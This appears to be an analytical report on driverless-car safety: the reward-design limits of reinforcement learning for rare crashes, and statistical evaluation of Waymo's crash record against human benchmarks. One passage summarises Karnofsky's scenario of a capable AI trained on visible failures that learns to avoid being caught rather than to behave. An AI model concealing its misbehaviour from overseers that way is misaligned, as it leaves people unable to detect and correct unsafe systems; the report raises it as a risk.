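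Machine-learning benchmarks mostly reward average performance, but a driving policy must also avoid rare fatal errors. On a well-known test of reading handwritten digits, the best programs get about 99.9 percent of 10,000 images right, and the ten or so mistakes are harmless. If a human driver makes 100 decisions per mile and has a fatal accident once per 100 million miles, only one decision in 10 billion is fatal. The figure of 100 is a guess, and most bad decisions on the road do no harm, but the gap between the two error rates would remain enormous even if the guess were wrong by a factor of ten. In 2022, this gap was a plausible explanation for why language models were advancing so quickly while driverless cars, after more than a decade of work, were still not in large-scale service.

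Since then, the evidence has moved in favour of the market argument. Waymo now lets anyone hail a driverless car in more than ten cities, and by its own count has far fewer serious crashes than its human benchmark. As the argument predicts, it had to become highly reliable before it could expand. However, Waymo also faced regulation. A state agency ended a rival's service within a month of a crash, so we still don't know how driverless taxi companies would behave if only customers restrained them.

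Customers are poorly placed to press operators to keep the probability of a serious crash low. A passenger who takes 500 ten-mile trips a year travels 5,000 miles. In a car with a serious crash rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile, the chance of such a crash over the year is 1 in 20,000. In a car with a rate a hundred times higher, it is 1 in 200, so 199 out of 200 passengers would still have a year without a serious crash and would have no reason to complain. They would notice a jerky ride or a long wait much sooner. Pedestrians and cyclists share the risk but have even less influence, because they aren't customers. Compensation claims make the operator pay for some of the harm it causes, but a small company can go bankrupt before it has paid in full.

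Research by the consultancy DG Cities, cited by the Department for Transport, found that safety was not a priority for many respondents. It also found that making self-driving cars safer than careful human drivers could significantly increase public support. People may care more about safety as voters and neighbours than when ordering a taxi.

Avride's robotaxi service in Dallas offers some direct evidence that a car with frequent crashes can find customers. Avride supplies the cars through the ride-hailing company Uber, with a human monitor on board. The Dallas Observer reports that its vehicles were in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin between the start of December 2025 and May 2026, one of them with an alleged minor injury. Federal investigators found that cars had moved into other vehicles' lanes, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. Uber tells customers when a robotaxi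 is coming and lets them switch to a human driver, but the cars still carried passengers, and it was the regulator that opened an investigation. This evidence is limited because we can't calculate a crash rate without mileage, and a service with monitors is still partly a test.

Commercial pressure to reduce the crash rate is also weakest at launch. If a new company's cars have a serious crash once per 10 million miles and drive 2 million miles in the first year, the company has an 82 percent chance of finishing the year without one. With the same software, the fleet in the table would have an expected 21 serious crashes. An established operator therefore has a strong financial reason to reduce the rate, while a newcomer can reasonably hope to be lucky, attract investors and improve the software later. If a rival is about to launch in the same city, waiting another year to improve the policy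 may look like the bigger risk. Regulators also face pressure to avoid delay. One reason the Department for Transport gave for not demanding more than careful and competent driving was that a higher standard would probably delay deployment and its expected safety benefits.

If driverless cars are already safer than the people they replace, every year of delay leads to avoidable deaths, which is a reason to deploy them sooner. But this argument works only after somebody has measured how safe the cars are, and a company under pressure to launch has an incentive to be optimistic about the measurement.

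The market leads companies to make their driving policies robust when failures are visible and the company is large enough to suffer for them. This is largely because publicity, crash reporting and the threat of suspension make a higher probability of catastrophe costly to the company, even though passengers cannot perceive that probability.

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the same pressure might not make more capable AI safe. He imagines companies that train their systems to stop giving false or offensive answers because customers object to them. The visible problems become rarer, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety, but a sufficiently capable system might learn to avoid being caught instead of learning to behave. In his story, the companies also keep going because they fear that a competitor will reach the market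 first.

A driving policy cannot hide a collision, and a fleet's accidents show up in police reports and insurance claims. Cruise's dispute with California was about what people, rather than the policy, had disclosed. Because the harm usually comes in separate crashes, a company can also correct a fault after the first few. If a system's first serious failure were beyond repair, its makers would have no such chance, however much money they stood to lose. The closest parallel in driving is the flooded street, where a system that had driven hundreds of millions of miles met a condition its designers had not handled and failed in a way that its average record gave no reason to expect.

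## Why does maximising average reward not keep catastrophes rare?

Suppose policy A earns 1.00 points per trip, before any penalty for crashing, and crashes once in 100,000 trips. Policy B drives more cautiously, earns 0.97 points and crashes once in 10 million trips. If a crash costs M points, their average rewards are

A: 1.00 − 10⁻⁵ × M

B: 0.97 − 10⁻⁷ × M

Policy A has the higher average reward as long as the crash penalty M is below 0.03/(10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁷), or about 3,030. With a penalty of 1,000, which is a thousand times the reward for a completed trip, A averages 0.99 and B averages 0.9699. An algorithm that maximises average reward perfectly would therefore choose A, even though A crashes a hundred times as often as B.

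A more cautious policy scores higher only if the crash penalty M exceeds the reward the policy gives up divided by the reduction in crash probability. That threshold rises as policies get safer. Suppose policy C earns 0.96 and crashes once in a billion trips. C scores higher than B only if M is above 101,000, so a designer who sets M at 10,000 to get B instead of A will not get C.

The designer could set M at ten billion, but a training algorithm can't compute these averages exactly. It estimates them from a limited number of episodes, and the estimates are very poor when crashes are rare. With M = 10,000, B is clearly better, averaging 0.969 against A's 0.90. Yet a batch of 1,000 trips driven by A has a 99 percent chance of containing no crash, and A then scores 1.00 and looks better than B. In most of the other batches, a single crash pulls A's score down to −9, far below B's. The difference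 between the policies' average scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 850,000 trips with each.

### Large penalties and noisy gradients

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) analysed this problem generally, using a reward R that lies between −1 and 1 for an episode without an accident and equals −r for an episode with one. Accidents with probability p contribute −pr to the average reward. When pr is much smaller than 1, a policy can gain more by completing an overtaking manoeuvre slightly more often than it loses through accidents. They concluded that r must be far larger than 1/p to keep the accident probability below p. For p = 10⁻⁹, the penalty must be well over a billion.

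The variance of R is the mean of R² minus the square of the mean of R. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the mean of R², and the mean of R is at most pr + (1 − p) away from zero. Therefore

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr²,

where the approximation holds for r well above 1/p. With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, accidents lower the average by 10 points, but the variance is 10¹¹ and the standard deviation about 316,000. Everything else the designer wants to encourage, such as smooth overtaking, has to show up as a difference of at most 2 points.

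Changing r does not make the accident term easier to estimate. Over N episodes, the estimate's relative error is about 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of accidents in the data, and r cancels out. An estimate within 10 percent needs about 100 accidents, which would take about 100 billion episodes at p = 10⁻⁹.

This noise enters training directly. Policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, run a batch of episodes and make the actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. Each episode gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters:

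R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. Because R multiplies the whole sum, noise in R becomes noise in the gradient. Longer episodes add more. In the merging manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied, an episode has about 250 steps, at ten steps a second.

The standard remedy is to subtract a number called a baseline from R. If every episode scores between 99 and 101, subtracting 100 leaves much smaller numbers and doesn't change the gradient on average. This achieves almost nothing when accidents are rare. In the example above, the average score is about −10, and subtracting −10 from a crash score of −10 billion still leaves roughly −10 billion. A baseline can also depend on the state, so that a car already sliding towards a wall has a very negative baseline and the algorithm doesn't penalise actions that came too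 late to matter. But the algorithm must then estimate the crash probability in each state from the same few accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as moving the variance from the reward to the baseline.

The penalty for an accident can't affect learning until an accident occurs in training, which takes 1/p episodes on average, where p is the probability of an accident in one episode. At p = 10⁻⁹ and 25 seconds an episode, that is a billion episodes, or about 790 years of simulated driving, and a run of that length still has a 37 percent chance of containing no accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat 1/p as a lower bound on the number of episodes needed by any algorithm that learns from average reward, so they put hard safety constraints outside the learned part of the system.

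The condition on the penalty is stricter than it needs to be, because it assumes that avoiding accidents lowers the reward by something like a full point per trip. A policy that slows down only where an accident is likely might lose a millionth of a point per trip. A penalty of just over 1,000 points would then be enough to justify removing a crash probability of 10⁻⁹. But the smaller penalty also makes accidents harder to detect in the average reward, which they now change by only a millionth of a point. If ordinary trips vary by about one point, estimating the average that precisely takes around 10¹² trips.

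### The crash penalties researchers use

Published rewards have crash penalties far too small for this to arise. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, examined ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving in detail, nine of which gave enough information to score particular trips. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Under seven of the nine rewards, the crash scores higher. (One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

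The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is one of the seven. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the car earns one point per metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route scores 501, and staying parked scores 0. A car that crashes there loses the 500 points it would have earned on the rest of the route, but almost nothing more.

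For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues worked out the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average, which they call the indifference point. One of these rewards is for crossing a junction. It gives 1 point for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. They assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and so scores 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second time limit scores −1. If q is the probability of a crash, driving and parking are equal when

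0.8(1 − q) − 10.1q = −1,

which gives q = 0.165. A car that crashes on one crossing in six does as well as a car that never moves. On a 20-metre crossing, this is one collision per 0.11 km. The other reward, from a paper on driving through crowds, breaks even at one collision per 1.02 km. By the rough estimate of Knox and colleagues, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes 2,000 times less often than that.

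Parking is a crude comparison, because the score for waiting depends on an arbitrary time limit and because training mostly compares one way of driving with another. The junction reward also does badly at comparing ways of driving. Each second of delay lowers the score by 0.05 points, and a crash scores 10.9 points less than a successful crossing. Saving a second therefore raises the average reward whenever it adds less than about 1 in 220 to the probability of a crash.

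The low penalties result partly from how researchers choose them. In all eight cases where Knox and colleagues learned how the reward was designed, the researchers had adjusted it by trial and error until the algorithm learned to drive acceptably. This tends to favour small crash penalties, because a policy that still drives badly learns to stay still when the penalty is large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. Either might prevent the car from learning to stay still, but the noise would return once the penalty was large and crashes were rare.

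They also suggest expressing the whole reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a ten-mile trip is worth $10 more than it costs to run, driving breaks even with staying parked at one death per 1.16 million trips, or 11.6 million miles. That is almost nine times the rate at which American drivers have fatal accidents. However, the same reward would strongly favour a safer policy, since reducing deaths to one per 100 million miles would be worth $8.84 a trip. An average that includes the right price for a death is a defensible objective, at least for a designer willing to set that price, but an algorithm still has to estimate the average.

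### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that learning can't easily make driverless cars safer because most driving data contain very little information about dangerous events. Suppose a share ρ of the training data is safety-critical, and the rest contributes nothing to the gradient on average. Each ordinary drive still shifts the policy's parameters slightly in an arbitrary direction, and these shifts cancel out only over a very large sample.

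Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate of the gradient with one that replaces the contribution of every ordinary sample with zero. Both have the same mean. If individual contributions are about as large in ordinary data as in critical data, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the other, where ρ is the fraction of samples that are critical. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. This is the same 1/ρ growth, because they define rarity as the logarithm of 1/ρ.

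Their assumption about the size of the contributions is plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. It fails under the enormous penalties that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered, because a crash then contributes far more to the gradient than an ordinary drive. Nearly all the variance comes from the crashes, so removing the ordinary data barely reduces it. With a small penalty, the variance from ordinary driving hides the crashes' effect on the gradient.

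Removing ordinary data doesn't add critical data either. Someone still has to collect a million samples to find one critical sample, and the search gets longer as the policy improves. Over a million episodes, a policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes produces about 1,000 crashes to learn from, while a policy that crashes once in a million produces about one.

Liu and Feng's earlier and longer version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), explains that the critical data should include near misses as well as crashes, because a policy needs examples of actions that avoided a collision as well as actions that caused one to improve. Liu and Feng also extend the argument to Q-learning, in which a network learns the value of each action in each state. If that value is the probability of a crash, it is zero for most actions in ordinary driving, so most of the errors the network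 is trained to correct are random ones left over from its initial parameters.

They also describe a "dilemma zone", in which cars are too unsafe to deploy widely but can't improve without the data that wide deployment would provide. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles show that a company can get out of this zone, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Can simulation supply the accidents?

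The 1/p bound assumes that scenes occur as often as they would on the road, but in simulation the designer can choose where episodes start. Suppose one trip in 10,000 includes an oncoming driver who ignores the turning car, and the policy crashes in one such scene out of 1,000. On ordinary trips, this crash happens once in 10 million trips. If every episode starts in that scene, it happens once in 1,000 episodes. Importance sampling, which weights each result to correct for the oversampling, can convert the figures back to natural frequencies. Liu and Feng have applied a related idea to safety testing, where they train the surrounding vehicles instead of the driving policy. Choosing where episodes start works only for scenes that a person or a search method has identified as dangerous.

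The bound also matters little early in training. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and what it learns from common crashes, such as braking for anything in its path, may prevent rare ones it has never experienced. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, and few of them can have had a serious crash during lessons. So 1/p limits only a learner that learns solely from sampled rewards, and it matters most late in training, when the remaining task is to reduce p from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹.

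Near misses are much more common than accidents, and a reward can penalise them in proportion to how close they were. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Balancing Progress and Safety* that a blocked car may get more reward by hitting the obstacle than by waiting. In the earlier left-turn example, which deducts 0.1 points for each second of waiting and 100 for a collision, waiting becomes worse than colliding after about 17 minutes. The researchers added a risk term that penalises the car for coming too close to other vehicles and obstacles, with distances based partly on worst-case braking. They then trained policies in CARLA, with and without this term, to cross junctions with no traffic lights. The table gives the share of test episodes that ended in a collision or off the road.

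| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with it | Off the road without it | Off the road with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 75% | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

The risk term lowered the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points, a relative reduction of 38 to 45 percent. But cars left the road more often, which offset part of the gain. The combined rate of collisions and road departures fell from 35.7 to 26.9 percent in the lightest traffic and from 62.7 to 51.6 percent in the densest.

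This is evidence that a graded signal helps, but it comes from policies that still crashed in about 20 to 39 percent of episodes. At those rates, crashes provide plenty of training signal, so the experiment doesn't test whether near misses can provide that signal when accidents occur only once in ten million trips. The answer probably depends on the kind of accident. Close passes precede many collisions between cars, but a car may drive into floodwater without first coming close to another car.

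A near-miss penalty can also have side effects. Knox and colleagues warn against rewarding behaviour that only tends to accompany good driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The cars that left the road in Abouelazm and colleagues' experiment may be another example, since steering off the road is one way to keep away from traffic.

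The designer can also run more episodes. A simulator that runs 100,000 times faster than real time covers 790 years of driving in three days. At p = 10⁻⁹, the 100 accidents needed for a reasonably precise estimate would take most of a year, which is slow but not unreasonable, and more computers would shorten it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained their own policy by self-play, with two groups of simulated cars taking turns to learn, but they present this as a demonstration and report no accident rate. Gigaflow, a much larger self-play system described later, is stronger counter-evidence to the idea that the 1/p scaling makes learning impractical.

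More episodes help only if accidents in the simulator resemble those on the road. Liu and Feng give the example of a traffic model whose probabilities for other drivers' behaviour are wrong by 10⁻⁴. This error is negligible for most purposes, but it is a hundred times larger than the probability of a one-in-a-million event. A policy trained on billions of episodes in such a simulator could become very good at avoiding accidents that hardly ever happen on the road, while learning nothing about some of the accidents that do happen there.

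The sampling argument therefore shows only that average reward over naturally occurring episodes contains too little information about rare accidents. Reinforcement learning may still produce a policy with a very low catastrophe probability, but the designer has to add the missing information through the choice of scenes, the measure of near misses or the accuracy of the simulator.

Suppose these methods reduce the combined probability of a serious accident from all causes in the simulator to 10⁻⁹ per trip. The simulator contains no floods, but the car meets a flooded road once in a million trips and has a serious accident in one flood out of ten. The total probability is then about 10⁻⁷ per trip, and floods account for 99 percent of it. Neither a larger crash penalty nor another trillion episodes would train the car to stop at the water, because nothing it does on a flooded road affects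 its average reward in that simulator.

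## How much road driving does it take to measure the probability?

Public roads contain floods and every other hazard at their natural frequency, so a crash rate measured there doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulator. The difficulty is the number of miles it takes. Suppose a car crashes at a constant rate of λ per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without a crash is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or about e^(−λn) when λ is small. If the car has driven n miles without a crash, we can reject any rate that would have made this less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate we can't reject satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, so

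λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a car has driven a million miles without a crash, its crash rate is below 3 per million miles, with 95 percent confidence. This bound comes from what statisticians call the rule of three.

If there have been crashes, the calculation uses the Poisson distribution. When the expected number of crashes is μ = λn, the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!. The lower end of the usual 95 percent interval for μ is the value at which k or more crashes have a probability of 2.5 percent, and the upper end is the value at which k or fewer crashes have that probability. Dividing both ends by n gives the interval for the crash rate λ.

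| Crashes observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

The upper end for zero crashes is 3.7 instead of 3 because this interval allows a 2.5 percent error at each end, while the rule of three allows 5 percent at the top. The top of the interval is 14 times the bottom with three crashes and 1.5 times the bottom with 100, regardless of how many miles were driven.

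The distance needed therefore depends on how common the crash is. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted human drivers' crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, excluding freeways. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The table uses its human crash rates. The third column gives the distance a fleet must drive without a crash of that kind to show that its rate is below the human rate. The last column gives the distance at which a fleet that crashes at half the human rate has an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that it is better than human drivers.

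| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles with no crash | Miles at half the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any in police records | 4.06 | 740,000 | 4.8 million |
| Injury or death | 1.51 | 2 million | 13 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | 880 million |

These are rates of vehicles involved in crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles, and a company that reports its fleet's crashes counts each of its own vehicles. According to Waymo, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would look almost 80 percent worse if its crashed vehicles were compared with the crash rate. The rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles for fatal crashes is about twice the national figure used earlier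 in this report, partly for this reason and partly because the IIHS figure leaves out freeways, which have fewer fatal crashes per mile than city streets.

### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of autonomous vehicles' safety, at least for deaths and injuries. They estimated that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report, cites its finding that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is 275 million.

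A precise estimate takes much longer. At 95 percent confidence, a count of k deaths has a relative error of about 1.96/√k, so measuring the death rate to within 20 percent takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover 22 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and 400 years to drive 8.8 billion. Paddock, quoted by GlobalSpec, said no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles by then.

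Waymo (2026) reported in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, three times that total. At this pace, 275 million miles take 16 months and 8.8 billion take 42 years. Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could demonstrate safety before selling rides. Their answer still holds, because Waymo drove most of these miles while already running a taxi service.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes of all kinds instead of deaths. He read RAND's graph as requiring only about a million miles for those, which 100 cars could drive in a year. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal, whether a human or software was driving.

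### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's online data hub compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It gives the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the counts in the table are calculated. For example, 55 fewer serious crashes and a 94.8 percent reduction mean that Waymo's cars had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The intervals are calculated with the Poisson method, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

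| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These figures describe the whole vehicle system, including the remote assistants who respond to its queries. A later section discusses how much of the system is reinforcement learning.

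The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected. They had 88 rear-end crashes, against 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the driver behind causes many of them.

The serious-injury reduction depends on three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The hub shows a 100 percent reduction in the other three cities because they had no such crashes, but these zeros are not equally informative. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, and the chance of having none at the human rate is less than 1 in 10,000. In June, Waymo reported no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had 1.2 over the same distance. The chance of having none there at the human rate is 30 percent.

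An earlier edition of the hub, covering the 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, also implies three serious crashes, against 38 expected. The fleet therefore drove about 100 million more miles in six months without adding a serious crash to the count, although human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. The count could still rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and marks it as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication.

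### What the mileage shows about deaths

The safety engineer Philip Koopman has long argued that any claim about deaths needs hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Waymo's total has now reached that range, but the company does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

At the human rate in the IIHS study, cars driving 271 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo has had at most three, not counting crashes with a missing police report, because its serious-injury category includes deaths. The table gives the upper bound on Waymo's fatal-crash rate for each possible number of fatal crashes.

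| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | 95% upper bound, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

The human rate is 2.2. If Waymo had at most one fatal crash, we could conclude that its rate is lower. If it had two or three, we could only rule out a rate more than about 30 percent above the human one.

This comparison is probably biased in Waymo's favor, because human drivers travel on faster roads. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of the crashes they counted for Waymo's driverless cars were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. A fifth of the human crashes, but none of Waymo's, were on roads with limits above 45 mph. If the human fatal-crash rate on the streets where Waymo drives were half as high, at 1.1 per 100 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes would fall to three,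 and even a record with no deaths would be only just statistically significant.

Bishop's reasoning gives a more favourable estimate. Human drivers have about 2.2 fatal crashes and 21 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, so about one serious-injury crash in ten is fatal, though the two rates come from different samples. If that ratio held for Waymo's cars, three serious-injury crashes would imply a fatal rate of about 0.1 per 100 million miles, a twentieth of the human rate. But driverless cars may have a different mix of crashes. They might avoid almost all the collisions that injure people at junctions and still drive into deep water at 40 mph, where an airbag gives little protection.

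Waymo also cites a simulation that reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but the simulation covers only the ways that humans already cause deaths.

The safer Waymo's cars are, the sooner road data can show that their fatal-crash rate is lower than the human rate. If their rate is a fifth of the IIHS human rate, Waymo needs about 290 million miles for an 80 percent chance of a significant result, a total it has probably passed since June. If their rate is half the human rate, it needs 880 million miles for the same chance, which would take until the middle of 2029 at 4 million miles a week.

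### The IIHS study

Waymo chose the outcomes on its hub and built the benchmark, and Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations. Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions in the crash reports that operators of driverless cars must file with NHTSA under its Standing General Order. These reports include many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. For each incident, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

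Of 736 crashes across all companies up to the end of 2024, 22 percent were judged to be crashes that would or might have been reported. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06, with an interval of 60 to 75 percent.

The result depends on which crashes the researchers excluded. Counting all 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in the sample would give 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human figure. Human drivers would have had 203 crashes in police records over the same distance, so Waymo's advantage disappears only if at least 139 of the 308 excluded crashes belong in the count, which seems unlikely. Across all companies, police involvement is recorded in the regulator's data for 16 percent of the excluded crashes. Adding back that share of Waymo's would raise its total to about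 113, still 44 percent below the human number. The researchers also cautiously counted all 39 "maybe" crashes. Without them, the reduction would be 88 percent.

The result was weaker in two of the four cities.

| City | Waymo crashes | Miles | Waymo rate per million (95% interval) | Human rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 (1.01 to 2.30) | 2.40 |
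| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 (0.43 to 2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 (0.44 to 13.0) | 3.48 |

Austin's two crashes are too few for a useful comparison, since the interval runs from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. In San Francisco, the reduction was only 35 percent, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. Human drivers in San Francisco had half as many recorded crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, but almost the same rate of injury crashes, 1.27 per million miles against 1.33. This pattern suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco never reached the police records, and Waymo (2025) describes systematic under-reporting of damage-only crashes in California. Arizona also has a lower reporting threshold, at $300 of damage compared with California's $1,000. For injury crashes,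 where these reporting differences matter less, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76 percent below the human rate.

IIHS is independent of Waymo, though researchers from both organisations helped write a checklist of good practice for such comparisons. Both analyses also rely on the mileage Waymo publishes and the crash reports it files. If Waymo failed to report some crashes, both estimated reductions would be too large. Waymo replies that it must report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that its sensors record contacts a human driver might miss.

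### Disputes about the human benchmark

NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for these crashes by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82 to 74 percent. The estimate is national and may not match each city, but making no correction would be worse, since Waymo has to report injuries that a human driver could leave unreported. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so the human figures for those are, if anything, probably too low.

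Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. Crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city, so it weights each area's human crash rate by the miles its cars drive there. This has a large effect. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.7 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.3 for human drivers in their IIHS study. Without the correction for under-reporting, Waymo's figure is 4.6, still more than three times theirs. Part of the remaining gap arises because the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco during that study. The published information does not show whether this explains the whole gap.

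To test how much the result depends on the benchmark, we can compare Waymo's overall injury rate on the hub, 0.67 per million miles, with the unadjusted human rate of 1.51 from the IIHS study, which gives a reduction of 55 percent. This comparison is biased against Waymo, because it counts every alleged injury for Waymo but only those in police records for human drivers. The confidence intervals don't cover uncertainty about the benchmark, since they allow only for chance in the number of crashes. Still, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if its benchmark were 5.6 times too high.

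Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a bar because the average includes drunk drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that having a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a driverless car "safe". Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are now, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober and attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses the objection, because it also compared Waymo with recent cars, which generally have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury than the general population of vehicles, and 90 percent fewer than the newest ones. The second comparison accounts for equipment more than sobriety, but it changed the result little.

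Insurance claims also provide evidence about fault, because liability usually depends on who caused the crash. The hub counts all crashes regardless of fault because it considers fault a legal question. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes. In 28 of the 64, it had been standing still. If Waymo's cars often provoked crashes by braking hard for no reason, other drivers would rear-end them more than usual. Among two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often per mile than human drivers, although with only 13 such crashes, the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

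Driverless taxis also travel empty part of the time, so their crashes have fewer people to injure. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS count, 31 were empty. Excluding crashes known to have caused only property damage, Waymo's rate was 75 percent below the human rate. If the empty cars had been as likely as the occupied ones to be in a crash with an injury, the reduction would have been about 66 percent. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes that set off their own airbags.

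The hub excludes freeways from all of these comparisons because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and the human benchmark also excludes them. Applying the 95 percent reduction to freeways would assume that the car handles merging at 65 mph as well as it handles city junctions, which can't be confirmed from this data.

### What other companies disclose

Teoh and colleagues read crash reports from all the companies that filed them, but could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. Other operators publish very limited mileage or none, and no federal rule requires them to. For Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, they found 53 crashes in the federal reports, ten of which people would or might have reported to the police. Ten such crashes would be more than double the human rate over a million miles, but a quarter of it over 10 million, and we can't tell which is closer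 without the mileage. For Cruise, they found 41 crashes of this kind in driverless operation, but again couldn't calculate a rate without the mileage.

Tesla has long published the distance its cars travel between crashes, but mostly for driver-assistance software that a person supervises. Drivers intervene to prevent some crashes, and they choose when to switch the system on, often on roads easier than a city centre, so the figures can't be compared with Waymo's, even if both count crashes that set off an airbag. Baidu, the Chinese company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis, operates mainly outside the United States, so the American reporting order does not apply to most of its cars. Without individual crash reports and local mileage for human drivers, outside researchers can't repeat the kind of comparison IIHS made.

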